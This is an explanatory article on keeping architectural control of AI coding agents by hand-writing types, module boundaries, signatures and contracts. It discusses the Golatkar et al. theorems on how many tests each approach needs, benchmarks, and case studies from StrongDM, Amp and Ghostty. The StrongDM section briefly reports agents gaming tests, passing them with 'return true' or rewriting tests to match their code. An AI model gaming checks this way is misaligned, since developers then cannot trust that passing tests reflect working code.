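# Keeping architectural control of AI coding agents by writing interfaces by hand

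## What it means to write the structure by hand and let an agent fill it in

Some programmers write the structure of a program themselves and have a *coding agent* fill it in. A coding agent is an AI model that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. The programmers define the data types, divide the program into modules, and write down each function's name, inputs and outputs. The agent then writes the code inside the functions. The aim is to avoid most of the typing and still have a program that people can understand and change. *Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) named a version of the practice and reported experiments on it, but the techniques it combines are decades older than AI models. How much control developers keep this way is still an open question, especially over behaviour that arises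 from several functions working together.

### A small example

Take an online shop that needs to give customers their money back. The developer writes this, in Python:

```python
@dataclass
class Order:
    id: str
    payment_id: str
    paid: int        # cents
    refunded: int    # cents

@dataclass
class Refund:
    order_id: str
    amount: int      # cents
    receipt: str

def refund(order: Order, amount: int) -> Refund:
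    """Return part or all of a paid order's price to the customer."""
    raise NotImplementedError
```

The last line is a placeholder. Other code can already refer to the function, but running it produces an error. An agent might replace the placeholder with this:

```python
    if amount <= 0 or amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
        raise ValueError("amount outside the refundable range")
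    receipt = payments.send_back(order.payment_id, amount)
    order.refunded += amount
    return Refund(order.id, amount, receipt)
```

The new code rejects an amount that is zero, negative or larger than what remains. It then calls the payments module to send the money, adds the amount to the order's running total, and returns a record.

The developer decided that money is a whole number of cents, that each order keeps a running total of its refunds, and that a refund takes an order and an amount and returns a record. The agent decided the rest. Its code treats a bad amount as an error, though it could have refunded whatever was left. It sends the money before updating the order, so if it crashes between those two lines, the customer has the money but the order doesn't show the refund, and a second request would pay out again. It doesn't write a log entry or check whether the person asking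 has the right to a refund. The shop may handle all of that somewhere else, but nobody can tell from this function.

In the example, the line that starts with `def` is the function's *signature*: its name, parameters and types, without its body. A *stub* is a signature with no working body, often accompanied by a description. The *interface* is everything a caller needs to know to use a module, including its signatures and its promised behaviour. Callers of `refund` have to be ready for an error when the amount is too large, so that error is part of the interface. Although the developer wrote the signature here, the agent wrote part of the interface.

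A *contract* can close that gap for one function by stating what the function requires before it runs and what it guarantees afterwards. For `refund`, the contract could require an amount above zero and no larger than `paid` minus `refunded`, and guarantee that `refunded` increases by exactly that amount. A contract for one function can't ensure a *global invariant*, which is a condition that several functions or modules must together keep true. For example, keeping an order's refunds from exceeding its payment depends on `refund` and on any code that cancels orders or corrects prices.

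The *architecture* of a program is how it is divided into modules, what data each module owns, and which modules may call which others. A *skeleton* expresses the architecture as types, module boundaries, permitted calls and stubs, and leaves the function bodies for an agent to fill in. The shop's skeleton might include, next to the `refund` stub, a rule that only the refunds module may call `payments.send_back`.

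A *cross-cutting flow* is behaviour that runs through many functions or modules, such as authorization, logging, transactions (groups of changes that must all happen or not happen at all) or the path of a piece of data. The crash between two lines is a fault in one of these flows. Handling it properly involves the code that receives the customer's request, the refund function, the payments module and the code that saves the order. A developer could approve every signature along the way without noticing that the record can end up not matching the money.

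### The three parts of architectural control

*Architectural control* means that the developer decides the structure, the code follows it, and the developer can foresee what a change will affect. A developer can have any one of these without the others.

The types and stubs above define the structure, but they do not make the code keep to it. An agent can edit them, for example by adding a parameter to `refund` or a field to `Order`, and it can write code in another module that contacts the bank directly. A type checker, which compares the types in a program without running it, catches callers that no longer match a changed signature, but not a well-typed call that the architecture forbids. To catch such a call, the developer needs an *architecture check*, an automatic test that code obeys a structural rule, such as which module may import which.

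Even when the developer decides the structure and the code follows it, at least to the letter, the developer may not foresee what a change will affect. Suppose the shop changes its payment company, and the developer expects to rewrite only the payments module. But an agent once wrote a monthly report that takes the date of each refund from the first ten characters of the receipt, because the old company's receipts happened to begin with a date. The new company's receipts don't, so the report breaks, even though every signature is intact, since a receipt is still a string, and a check on imports passes.

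Foresight also depends on what a person knows, so it can fade even when the code doesn't change. An experiment showing that agents' code follows the intended structure more closely therefore doesn't show whether anyone could predict what a change would break.

### Where the idea comes from

David Parnas made the classic argument about foresight in a 1972 paper on how to divide systems into modules. He compared two designs for a small program that builds an index. One had a module for each processing step, such as reading the input, sorting and printing. In the other, each module hid a design decision from the rest, such as how the program stores its lines of text. Both designs could work, but when Parnas considered likely changes, he found that storing the lines differently affected every module in the first design and only one in the second. He advised starting with the decisions that are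 difficult or likely to change, and putting a module boundary around each.

De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, argues that this principle still holds for agents, because generated code does not automatically respect hidden design decisions or the reasons behind an architecture. The paper is an interpretation of public talks, essays and earlier research, not a measurement. The receipt example suggests one way the problem could arise. Programmers on another team may never have seen the inside of the payments module, so they are unlikely to rely on its details. An agent that searches the whole repository can read every implementation in it and write code that depends on any of them. Hiding a decision behind an interface may therefore restrain an agent less than it restrained Parnas's colleagues.

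Contracts come from Bertrand Meyer, whose 1992 article *Applying "Design by Contract"* describes the mutual obligations of a function and its caller: the caller must meet the function's requirements, and the function must then deliver what it guarantees. If `refund` is called with minus five cents, the bug is in the caller, but if the call is valid and the total is wrong, the bug is in `refund`. Agreeing on these obligations beforehand makes it clear which code to repair, which is useful when an agent has written both.

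The closest precursor to this approach is program sketching, which Armando Solar-Lezama developed in the 2000s and which Golatkar and colleagues call a direct precedent for skeletons. The programmer writes a partial program that fixes the solution's structure but leaves holes. A synthesizer, a program that searches for code, fills the holes so that the result agrees with a reference implementation or passes a set of tests. A synthesizer is far more limited than an agent because it needs a precise statement of what counts as correct, while an agent can work from one line of English. But a synthesizer can only fill the holes, so its code always keeps the programmer's structure, whereas somebody has to check that an agent's code does.

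In *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code* (March 2025), the developer and blogger Simon Willison describes the practice with ordinary chat models. For production code, he gives the model detailed instructions. "I get to act as the function designer", he writes, while the model builds the body. One prompt he reproduces contains the signature of a Python function, `download_db`, which takes a web address and a size limit and returns the location of a file. The prompt then says that the function must refuse a file whose declared size exceeds the limit, stop with an error if the download turns out larger than declared, and confirm at the end that the file is a valid database. Willison estimated that writing the function himself would have taken most of fifteen minutes, compared with fifteen seconds for the model.

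Willison's prompt leaves much less open than the refund stub does, and its paragraph on behaviour is close to a contract. Developers are responsible for getting right whatever they specify themselves. The signature, for example, sets the default size limit to 5 × 1025 × 1025 bytes, where Willison presumably meant 1024. He was also designing only one function, and he kept how it fitted with the others in his head. A skeleton writes that down for the whole program.

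### How it differs from other ways of using an agent

The loosest way to use an agent is to give it only a task, such as "add refunds to the shop", and let it choose the types, modules and behaviour. In early 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term *vibe coding* for the extreme version, in which a person accepts every change without reading it. Willison notes that Karpathy suggested it for throwaway weekend projects.

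A developer can be much more careful than that and still leave the structure to the agent. A *behavioural specification* describes what the whole program does, through examples, rules or tests. For the shop, it might include the rule that a customer who paid 4,000 cents and has been refunded 1,500 can get at most 2,500 more. An *end-to-end test*, which uses only the whole program's inputs and outputs, can check this by placing an order and requesting refunds. Willison took roughly this approach to a web page that lists the history of his small tools. He specified the format of the intermediate data, looked at the results, asked for corrections, and never read the script that gathered the data. The initial version took about 17 minutes and cost 61 cents.

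A *structural specification* describes how the program is divided up, in prose or as a skeleton. The difference matters because programs with different structures can satisfy the same behavioural specification. For example, one version of the shop keeps a running total of refunds on each order, as above. Another stores every refund as a separate dated row and adds up the rows when it needs the total. Customers see no difference, and the end-to-end tests pass on both. But if the shop later wants to show customers when each refund happened, only the version with rows will have the dates. A fixed structure also lets the developer write a *local test*, a test of one component through its own interface, before the component has a body. Without a skeleton, the developer cannot know that a function called `refund` will exist.

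People could most easily confuse writing a skeleton with approving a plan, where the agent proposes a design before it edits anything and the developer reads it and agrees. The difference is who makes the design choices, not the amount of detail, because plans can be very detailed. ZeroRepo, a system that Golatkar and colleagues describe, first builds a graph of a repository's capabilities, files, data flows and functions, then generates the whole repository from it. A plan with the line "add a `refunded` field to the order" looks harmless, and a developer can approve it without thinking of the rows. Someone who has to write the `Order` type is at least more likely to consider what an order should record.

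This distinction is easy to overstate. A reviewer who rewrites half the plan ends up close to a hand-written skeleton, and a developer who writes stubs in five minutes has not decided very much. A second difference is that a skeleton is code, so it can stay in the repository, where a type checker compares it with each new body. A prose plan that nobody keeps doesn't constrain the agent's next session.

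### What agents can do in December 2026

Agents do not need a skeleton to produce code that runs. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In an account published by Anthropic, the payments company Stripe says Claude Fable 5 carried out a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. This is a customer's story on a vendor's page, and migrations are probably a favourable case, since someone has usually decided beforehand what the final code should look like. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also says the newer models helped its own engineers with migrations that were otherwise infeasible.

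A separate question is whether the people responsible for a codebase would accept an agent's work. The benchmark in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) measures this more directly than most. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers build tasks from the repositories they maintain, at over 40 hours per task. The maintainers also define what "mergeable" means in their own projects, as in the first version of the benchmark, described in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Each solution earns a weighted total over a list of criteria, but gets zero if it fails any criterion that the graders marked as blocking. The score is therefore not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge.

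Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch in October 2026 with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 49.1% in the comparison Anthropic published in November. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task on average and scored lower than at a cheaper setting. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks just behind Fable 5.2, though on a general index rather than on mergeable code.

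The benchmark's standard is stricter than everyday practice, so a score of 49.1% does not mean that half of what agents write is bad. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project had adopted, and Cognition's audits frequently found subtle edge cases in those adopted changes. The prompts also leave out constraints on purpose. Cognition considers models very good at following long, careful specifications, so it built the benchmark to test what they infer without being told, such as the need to reuse a codebase's existing abstractions, follow its conventions, and write tests that catch real bugs. In one kind of task, the prompt describes a bug in one code path, and the agent has to fix it there and also find and fix the same bug in a neighbouring path.

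A skeleton makes some of these unstated constraints explicit. If the developer wants the agent to reuse the existing `Order` type, the signature can require it. Signatures don't rule out the bug in the neighbouring path, because both functions can have the signatures the developer gave them and still be wrong in the same way.

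## Deciding whether to fix the structure or only the behaviour

A skeleton takes time to write and commits the developer to decisions that may turn out to be wrong. The developer can instead specify and test only the behaviour, and leave the structure to the agent. A skeleton is worth writing only if there is some reason to think it will do more good than the same hours spent on tests.

### The case for specifying only behaviour

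A customer of the shop wants the right refund and doesn't care which module sent it. If the tests cover everything that matters to customers, any structure that passes them is good enough, and the agent can rearrange the code whenever the requirements change. The developer doesn't need to be a good architect either. And since agents have made rewriting easy, a poor structure may cause less trouble than it used to.

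StrongDM, a security software company, has taken this position nearly to its limit. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, the company's three-person AI team must not write or review code. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of a machine-learning model, which engineers judge by the model's behaviour because they can't understand it by reading the weights.

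The team soon found that ordinary tests weren't enough. An agent can pass a narrowly written test with `return true`, and it can rewrite a test in the codebase to match the code. So the team wrote scenarios, which are end-to-end stories of what a user does, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model estimates what fraction of the runs would satisfy the user. The team also built working imitations of Slack, Jira, Google Drive and other services its software depends on, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits.

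Simon Willison visited StrongDM's AI team in October 2025, three months after it formed, and saw working demonstrations. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), he calls the approach a glimpse of one possible future but balks at the price. McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 a day on AI usage per engineer, which Willison calculates is about $20,000 a month. Neither gives a defect rate or says how hard the unreviewed code is to change.

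The other argument for leaving structure alone is that agents will be the ones reading the code. Culverhouse (2025), in *A Codebase by an Agent for an Agent*, describes using the coding agent Amp to translate a library for text-based user interfaces from Zig into TypeScript. Amp gave the name `present()` to the function that swaps the current screen with the next one, and Culverhouse renamed it `swapScreens()`. He then kept seeing the agent search for `present()`, fail to find it, and try something else. When he stopped dictating names and file locations, the agent worked faster and for longer. He reports that it is now remarkably good at using the framework it wrote.

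Culverhouse works on Amp, which sells for $20 or $200 a month, according to Amp's *Subscriptions, At Last*. He made no controlled comparison and admits he doesn't know why the agent does so well. He guesses the reason is that the framework resembles Flutter, a popular toolkit that was in the model's training data. He had also already designed the library once, in Zig, so the agent had a human design to follow, and he gave up control mostly over names and file layout.

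Still, when a name doesn't matter much to the developer writing the skeleton, the agent's first choice is probably the better one. But in this story, it was the agent's work that improved. Culverhouse says the agent chose file layouts that hadn't occurred to him. He doesn't say whether he can still predict what a change will affect, which is the part of architectural control most at risk.

### Counting the tests

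Golatkar and colleagues argue against fixing only the behaviour by asking how many tests that would take. They also have a commercial interest, since the paper comes from Amazon Web Services, which makes Kiro, a tool for developing software from specifications. But their argument is mathematical, so readers can check it themselves.

Let *H* be the set of all programs that the agent could produce for a task, and let *G* be the subset that the user would accept. A test consists of an input and its correct output, and *D* is a set of tests. Before any tests, the agent has some probability of writing each program in *H*. Statisticians call these starting probabilities a *prior*. Each test eliminates the programs that get it wrong, and the survivors keep their relative probabilities. P(*G* | *D*) is then the probability that the agent's program is acceptable, given the tests in *D*. If the user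 can tolerate a probability δ of failure, say 5%, the number of tests needed is the size of the smallest *D* for which

P(*G* | *D*) ≥ 1 − δ.

"Smallest" means that the user chooses the tests as well as anyone could. A real user will need more.

A skeleton *S* narrows *H* down to the programs with that structure. Without one, the agent picks a structure itself, and the probability of success is an average over the structures it might pick:

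P(*G* | *D*) = Σ P(*S* | *D*) × P(*G* | *D*, *S*).

The sum is an average over all structures *S*. A user who supplies a skeleton replaces that average with a single term. Even without tests, this helps if the agent succeeds more often within the user's structure than it does on average when it chooses its own, and does harm if the agent succeeds less often.

Golatkar and colleagues use NumPy, a Python library for working with arrays of numbers, as their practical example. Its rules for selecting parts of an array have many edge cases, and a test suite would need many examples to cover them. Most of the rules follow from one structural decision to treat an array as a *strided view*, meaning a starting point in memory and a distance to jump to reach the next element. To select every second element, the program doubles the jump and copies nothing. Changing an element of the selection also changes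 the original array, because both refer to the same memory. An agent that stored each selection as a separate copy would have to imitate such behaviour case by case.

### Two structures for the same small program

Theorem 2.1 in the paper says that two structures can allow equally many programs and still need wildly different numbers of tests. The proof uses *parity*. A program receives *d* bits and has to return 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. With *d* = 10, there are 1,024 possible inputs. In Python, the two structures could look like this, with the names in capitals standing for whatever the agent decides:

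```python
# Structure A: EXCEPTION is a list of ten bits, or None
def odd(bits):
    answer = sum(bits) % 2
    if bits == EXCEPTION:
        answer = 1 - answer
    return answer

# Structure B: COUNTED is a list of ten values, each True or False
def odd(bits):
    return sum(b for b, counted in zip(bits, COUNTED) if counted) % 2
```

Structure A lets the agent include one exception, an input for which the program gives the wrong answer. The exception can be any of the 1,023 inputs other than ten zeros, or there can be none, which makes 1,024 possible programs. In structure B, the agent decides for each of the ten bits whether to count it, which also makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 programs. The only correct program in A is the one without an exception, and the only correct program in B is the one that counts every bit. The proof assumes that the agent is equally likely to write any of the 1,024.

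In structure A, a test eliminates only the program whose exception is the tested input, because all the others return the correct output. After 1,022 different tests, the correct program and one wrong program could remain, both equally likely. A user who wants a better than even chance of success therefore needs all 1,023 tests.

In structure B, ten tests are enough. Each test sets a different bit to 1 and the others to 0. The correct answer is 1, and every program that ignores that bit returns 0, so the test eliminates half of the remaining programs. After all ten tests, only the program that counts every bit remains. Nine tests are not enough, whichever ones the user picks, because a test never eliminates more than half of the remaining programs, and halving 1,024 nine times leaves two. For any *d*, structure A needs 2ᵈ − 1 tests and structure B needs *d*.

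Now suppose the user writes the ten one-bit tests and the agent uses structure A. The tests eliminate ten wrong programs and leave 1,014, of which one is correct. All ten tests pass, but the user has a 1 in 1,014 chance of having the right program. The same tests would have guaranteed success in structure B. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that a user can't know whether a test suite is sufficient without knowing the structure of the code, which the agent hasn't written yet.

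In the model, tests designed for structure B make the agent more likely to use structure A, because they catch fewer mistakes in A. After the ten tests, 1,014 programs remain in A and only one in B, so if the agent was equally likely to choose either structure at the start, the odds are 1,014 to 1 that it has used A.

### Errors that later code hides

A program's output can be correct even when one of its components is wrong, because later code may hide the mistake. Suppose the shop has a function that calculates how much of an order is still refundable, and its result is one cent too high. A later step limits every payment to the money that remains. An end-to-end test of a full refund passes because the limit removes the extra cent, but a local test of the calculation fails.

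Theorem 2.2 shows how large the difference can get. It considers a program with *n* stages, each of which reads one bit of the input and one bit from the stage before it, then passes one bit on. The user can see only the last stage's output, which should always be 0. In the proof, the agent writes a correct program half of the time. The other half of the time, it writes a program that works like a combination lock. Each stage passes on a 1 only if its input bit matches its bit of a secret code and the previous stage, if there is one, also passed on a 1. This program outputs 1 only when the input is the secret code.

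With 20 stages there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible codes, all equally likely, and each end-to-end test rules out one of them. After *m* different tests, the probability that the program is correct is 1 / (2 − *m*/2ⁿ). This probability starts at one half. The user needs 932,068 tests to be 90% sure, and all 1,048,576 to be certain.

If the skeleton makes each stage available for testing, the user can test each one separately. A stage has two one-bit inputs, so four tests show everything it does, and 80 tests cover all 20 stages. These tests will find the lock because they can give a stage a 1 directly instead of searching for an input that produces one.

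### What tests of output cannot show

Some requirements leave no trace in the output at all. The shop's customers, for instance, can't tell whether it stores refunds as a running total or as dated rows. Proposition 2.3 turns this into a limit on what tests can achieve. Suppose an agent writes a program with the right behaviour 80% of the time, but a program that is also easy to maintain only 20% of the time. A test of the output never eliminates a program with the right behaviour, so it can't change the proportion of maintainable programs among them. No matter how many tests the user adds, the chance of getting a maintainable program stays at or below 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. In general, if all the acceptable programs behave like a reference program,

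P(*G* | *D*) ≤ P(*G*) / P(programs that behave like the reference).

Data from real repositories support the same conclusion. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) found almost no relationship between whether agents' bug fixes passed the tests and whether they respected the project's design constraints (an association of at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). The fixes that passed the tests but broke a constraint often left out security checks or mishandled errors, so the problems went beyond style.

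Golatkar and colleagues go too far when they infer from the proposition that a skeleton is the user's only means of getting an acceptable program in this situation. The proposition covers only tests that check returned values, and a developer can also ask for a design in prose, review the code, or run an architecture check. The benchmark *SWE-Gate* (2026) gives agents bugs to fix together with an engineering requirement, and uses one automatic test for the fix and another for the requirement. Every task includes a sample fix that passes the first test and fails the second. So at least some of what functional tests miss can be tested, provided somebody has written the requirement down.

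### Weak points in the argument

The parity example assumes that the program must be exactly right. A wrong program errs on one input in 1,024 in structure A, and on half of all inputs in structure B. A user who can accept one wrong answer in a thousand random inputs needs no tests for structure A, whereas structure B without tests would probably give wrong answers half the time. By that standard, structure A, the "bad" one, is much safer. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that their exponential results apply to exact behaviour, not to a fixed, tolerable error rate. Which standard applies depends on the program. If the shop pays out double for one particular amount, someone may find the error and exploit it a thousand times, but nobody will notice if a chart is off by a pixel for one particular amount.

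The starting probabilities are also invented. No trained model is as likely to add an arbitrary exception as to leave it out. If the agent wrote the version without an exception 95% of the time, a user who tolerates a 5% risk would need no tests. The combination lock is just as contrived. If changing a stage's input bit always changed its output bit, no stage could hide an error, and 21 end-to-end tests would establish the behaviour of all 20 stages. The paper notes that "depth alone does not imply hardness". However, StrongDM's agents did write code that worked only for a narrow test, so programs that look right only where someone has tested them do occur in practice.

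Local tests also have drawbacks that a count of tests doesn't capture. To write the 80 tests, the user must know what every stage should do with every input, which amounts to having designed the program's internals. The tests also reject programs that reach the correct output through different intermediate values. When the parts have to cooperate in ways that no local test covers, the user also needs end-to-end tests, and the paper treats these additional tests in a separate theorem.

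The most serious gap is that the theorems compare structures somebody has already supplied, so they don't show that a developer will choose B. A developer who writes structure A by hand has locked in the version that needs 1,023 tests, when an agent trained on millions of programs might have picked B unprompted. The paper's experiments don't close this gap, because they took their skeletons from finished programs that already worked. The case for writing the structure by hand therefore depends on whether the developer, who knows the business and what is likely to change, will choose better than the agent. The developer may well choose better for a shop's refund rules, but probably not for the inside of a sorting routine.

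Despite these objections, whether a set of tests is sufficient does depend on the structure of the code, even if the difference is rarely a factor of a hundred. Proposition 2.3 also still holds, and it needs no special example, because programs with identical outputs pass identical tests.

### What agents choose when nobody specifies the structure

A developer who specifies only behaviour still gets a structure. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents now make architectural decisions that almost nobody reviews as such. From a survey of six tools, it describes five ways this happens. Different models structure code differently, so switching models is an architectural choice. When an agent divides a job among sub-agents that each work on certain files, that division can become the module boundaries. Where the developer has written no rules, the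 agent follows whatever was common in its training data. Templates for new projects include a framework, a database and a login system. Finally, each tool has its own way of connecting to outside services, which the finished program inherits.

Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build a customer-service chatbot three times, with a different prompt each time. When the prompt asked for answers to product questions from a list, the agent wrote 141 lines in two files. When the prompt required answers in a fixed data format, it wrote 472 lines in four files, including code to retry and to fall back on a substitute answer. The third prompt asked for a chatbot that could search a knowledge base, look up accounts and hand customers over to a person, and the agent wrote 827 lines in six files, with a database.

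Konrad and colleagues attribute the difference to wording alone, but the three prompts asked for different things, and a chatbot that looks up accounts needs more code than one that doesn't. They also ran each prompt only once. The choice of database is better evidence for their point than the line counts, because the prompt, as they summarise it, doesn't mention storage, and replacing a database later can be a lot of work. Their claim that almost nobody reviews such choices is plausible, but they didn't ask any developers.

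In a cleaner comparison, described in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the features, data fields and 25 web routes of a task-management program, but told it nothing about the program's structure. In all three attempts it produced a working program with every route, and put the data in a shared store that the code for every route could use. Canedo's design gave each service its own data and had the services communicate through an event bus, a channel on which one service publishes messages and others listen. None of the three programs had an event bus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also acted as the judge, and gave the three programs an average of 3 out of 10 for following the architecture, compared with 7.67 for programs written after the agent had read a prose description of the design.

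The low score mostly shows that an agent doesn't guess a design that nobody mentioned. For a small program that keeps everything in memory, a shared store might be the better choice. But which part of a program owns the data is one of its most consequential design decisions, and someone who looked only at test results wouldn't have known that the agent had made it.

Such early decisions can last. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 add sixty business rules, one after another, to two versions of a web application, one built with the framework Spring and the other with OfficeFloor. In the Spring version, the agent adds a rule by inserting statements into an existing function, while in the OfficeFloor version each rule becomes a new function in a chain. Under plain requests, 34% of the changes in the Spring version went into a single file. This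 fell to 12% when the agent also received the formula that scored the structure. The OfficeFloor version was at 11% under plain requests. None of the paper's written instructions or automatic quality checks changed this figure much, but adding a second agent to review each change raised it to 15%.

The experiment suggests that a structure holds through sixty changes when it determines where new code goes, and that otherwise the result depends on what each prompt contains. It doesn't show that spreading rules across many functions is better, because the more concentrated code did better on comprehension, cost and time. Sagenschneider, who is affiliated with OfficeFloor, reports these results even though they go against that interest.

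There is also evidence that letting agents work freely on an existing structure does little harm, at least for a while. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) followed 151 Java repositories and compared those that had adopted coding agents with those that hadn't yet. They looked for *architectural smells*, patterns such as modules that depend on each other in a circle. Over six months, the projects with agents gained code but not proportionally more smells. People had presumably settled the main structure of these established projects long before, so the agents may simply have followed it. Six months is also a short time for this kind of damage to appear. The study didn't cover projects that an agent starts from an empty folder, where a skeleton would matter most.

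### When a hand-written structure is worth its cost

Writing a skeleton takes effort once, and the skeleton helps whenever somebody changes the code or has to work out what a change will affect. Writing the structure by hand is therefore worthwhile when the code will be in use for years, when several parts of it share data, or when several people maintain it. It isn't worthwhile for prototypes and throwaway scripts.

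The code's expected lifetime matters because small structural problems accumulate. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises research in which agents' code deteriorated faster than people's over long series of changes. In another study it cites, more capable models tended to write more bloated and tightly connected code, and detailed prompts didn't prevent this. *The Phoenix Architecture* (2026) argues that architecture becomes more important if long-lived code gives way to code that agents can always write again, because code that was hard to reproduce preserved the architectural knowledge in it, and easy rewriting removes that protection. For example, the shop can replace its refund code as often as it likes, but each new version has to read the orders that the old one saved.

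Mistakes are more serious when functions share data, because an error in one can expose or corrupt what belongs to another. Shuvo, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context Before Code*, built two systems with AI-generated code, one of which stored documents for many separate projects. Early versions of the generated code did not filter database queries by project, so one project's users could have reached another's data. Across both systems, the code usually lacked rules about isolation and access unless the developers had spelled them out. This is one team's account of its own work, but the omission is typical, since a demonstration with a single project works without the filter. A hand-written signature that requires a project's identifier makes the filter harder to omit, though the agent can still write a body that ignores the identifier.

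When several people maintain the code, its structure also has to help those who weren't there when it was written find things. A lone developer can ask the agent to explain the code and act on the answer, but members of a team need a shared understanding of the system, or two of them will change the same behaviour in different places. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* warns that an engineer who has "offloaded comprehension to the machine is flying blind". That is an opinion, but it reasonably describes someone who approves changes to code whose layout nobody on the team chose.

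For a prototype, it makes more sense to fix only the behaviour. A prototype is often built to find out what the program should do, and until that is known the developer has little basis for choosing data types or boundaries. Imposing a structure can also make the agent's job harder, with no benefit in return if the code will soon be deleted. Canedo cites *Constraint Decay*, a study by Dente and colleagues in which additional architectural constraints lowered agents' results by an average of 30 percentage points across 80 tasks.

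StrongDM's software is an exception to the rule, since its team specifies only behaviour for a product that manages people's access permissions. But the team also built replicas of half a dozen commercial services to test against, and few projects have the budget for that. Prototypes are a more common exception, because they stay in use longer than planned. The time to write down the structure is when the first real customer's data goes in or a second person starts changing the code, because after that more records and habits come to depend on the agent's choices every week. If there is time for only part of a skeleton, the types of the shared data and the list of modules that may change that data should come first, and details such as the names of helper functions can be left to the agent.

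## Writing the skeleton: data types, module boundaries, signatures and contracts

The parts of a skeleton depend on each other, which suggests an order for writing them. Signatures use data types, so the types come first. A contract describes changes to data, so the developer has to decide which module owns that data before writing the contract. A developer can choose the types and their owners, draw the module boundaries, list the permitted calls, write the signatures, and add contracts and then invariants before bringing in the agent. Each step leaves the agent fewer decisions and rules out some wrong programs.

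Golatkar and colleagues invented `booklend`, an example package small enough to follow through all the steps. Its one class, `Library`, tracks how many copies of each title are on the shelf and how many are on loan. The method `lend` hands out copies, `available` reports how many are left, and `checkin` takes copies back.

### Data types and their owners

Golatkar and colleagues store the library's books in two dictionaries, which map each title to a number of copies:

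```python
class Library:
    _available: dict[str, int]   # copies on the shelf
    _on_loan: dict[str, int]     # copies lent out
```

According to its description, the package lends copies "to a reader", but neither of these two dictionaries stores the reader, so the librarian can't find out who has the poems, however the function bodies are written. A list of loans, each with a reader, a title and a date, would hold that information. If the library wants to send reminders, the two dictionaries are the wrong choice, and they are easiest to replace now, because no other code depends on them yet.

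The types don't determine who may change the numbers. Suppose an agent later adds a reservations page in another file and writes this:

```python
library._available[title] -= 1
```

Code with correct types can still take a copy off the shelf without lending it out. In their architecture document for `booklend`, Golatkar and colleagues rule this out in one sentence: `Library` owns all the lending state, and callers use its public methods. Python doesn't enforce this rule, since the underscore in `_available` marks it as private only by convention. The rule also doesn't specify how lending should behave.

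Good stubs can't make up for badly chosen types, as Mitchell Hashimoto found when he added a feature to Ghostty, the terminal program he develops. After a Ghostty update prompt interrupted a demo in an OpenAI keynote, he wanted to replace the pop-up with a small notice inside the window. *Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature* (Hashimoto, 2025) includes every session he had with the agent, including the failures.

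Hashimoto normally decides the structure himself. In an interview four months earlier, *Agentic Engineering in Action* (2025), he called himself more or less the project's architect, who works out the code structure, the data flow and where state lives. This time he didn't know what the update notice should look like, so he asked the agent, Amp, to plan the user interface. Amp's transcript, *Custom update notifications in SwiftUI*, shows that the plan also included a *view model*, the data that sits between the screen and the code behind it. It recorded which of ten states the update was in, with optional fields for progress, details and an error. Hashimoto found the plan agreeable enough and told the agent to build it.

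Amp, the agent, built a promising notice, but a bug hid it when the window had tabs. Amp failed to fix the bug several times, and so did Hashimoto, who eventually put the notice in the window's bottom corner for the affected styles. Between these attempts, he had Amp clean up its code. In one cleanup session, *Move update view model to AppDelegate*, Amp corrected a design in which each window owned a copy of the update's state, although an update concerns the whole application.

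He then turned to the code that would connect to Sparkle, the framework that installs updates on macOS. He wrote a file of incomplete functions by hand, with TODO comments, and asked the agent to complete it. Hashimoto often works this way, using descriptive function names and parameters, and says it usually goes very well. In Amp's *Implement UpdateDriver for macOS Sparkle updates*, the agent fills in the file and the program builds without errors. The code worked, but Hashimoto threw all of it away because it mixed several concerns and kept state in the wrong place.

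He studied the code and traced the problem to the view model. Sparkle requests decisions from the application, such as whether to install an update, and supplies a function to call with the answer. The agent had stored these functions in the file it was completing, probably because the view model had no place for them. The optional fields also allowed combinations that make no sense, such as a download without a progress figure or an idle updater with an error.

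Hashimoto rewrote the view model by hand as a *tagged union*, a type whose value is always exactly one of several cases, each with its own data. In Python, and much shortened, the change looks like this:

```python
# Before: one record with optional fields
class UpdateModel:
    state: str                # "idle", "checking", "downloading", ...
    progress: float | None
    details: Details | None
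    error: Error | None

# After: each state has its own data
class Checking:
    cancel: Callable[[], None]

class UpdateAvailable:
    release: Release
    reply: Callable[[Choice], None]

class Downloading:
    progress: float

UpdateState = Idle | Checking | UpdateAvailable | Downloading   # and so on
```

A progress figure now exists only during a download, and the function that answers a question comes with the question. The agent converted the remaining code to the new type and, in Amp's *Remove deprecated UpdateUIActions from codebase*, removed a separate structure for the buttons' actions that had become redundant. The new types didn't rule out every mistake. When Hashimoto asked at the end what he might have missed, the agent's list in Amp's *Potential improvements for macos update feature* included progress values outside the range 0 to 1 and startup errors that the code silently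 discarded.

The feature took 16 sessions, $15.98 in model usage and, by Hashimoto's generous estimate, eight hours. He believes he finished sooner than he would have alone, though he had nothing to compare it with. This is one developer's experience with an agent from 2025, and a current agent might have questioned the view model before building on it. Still, the type underneath the stubs he wrote was not his own; it came from a plan he had approved while thinking about what the notice should look like.

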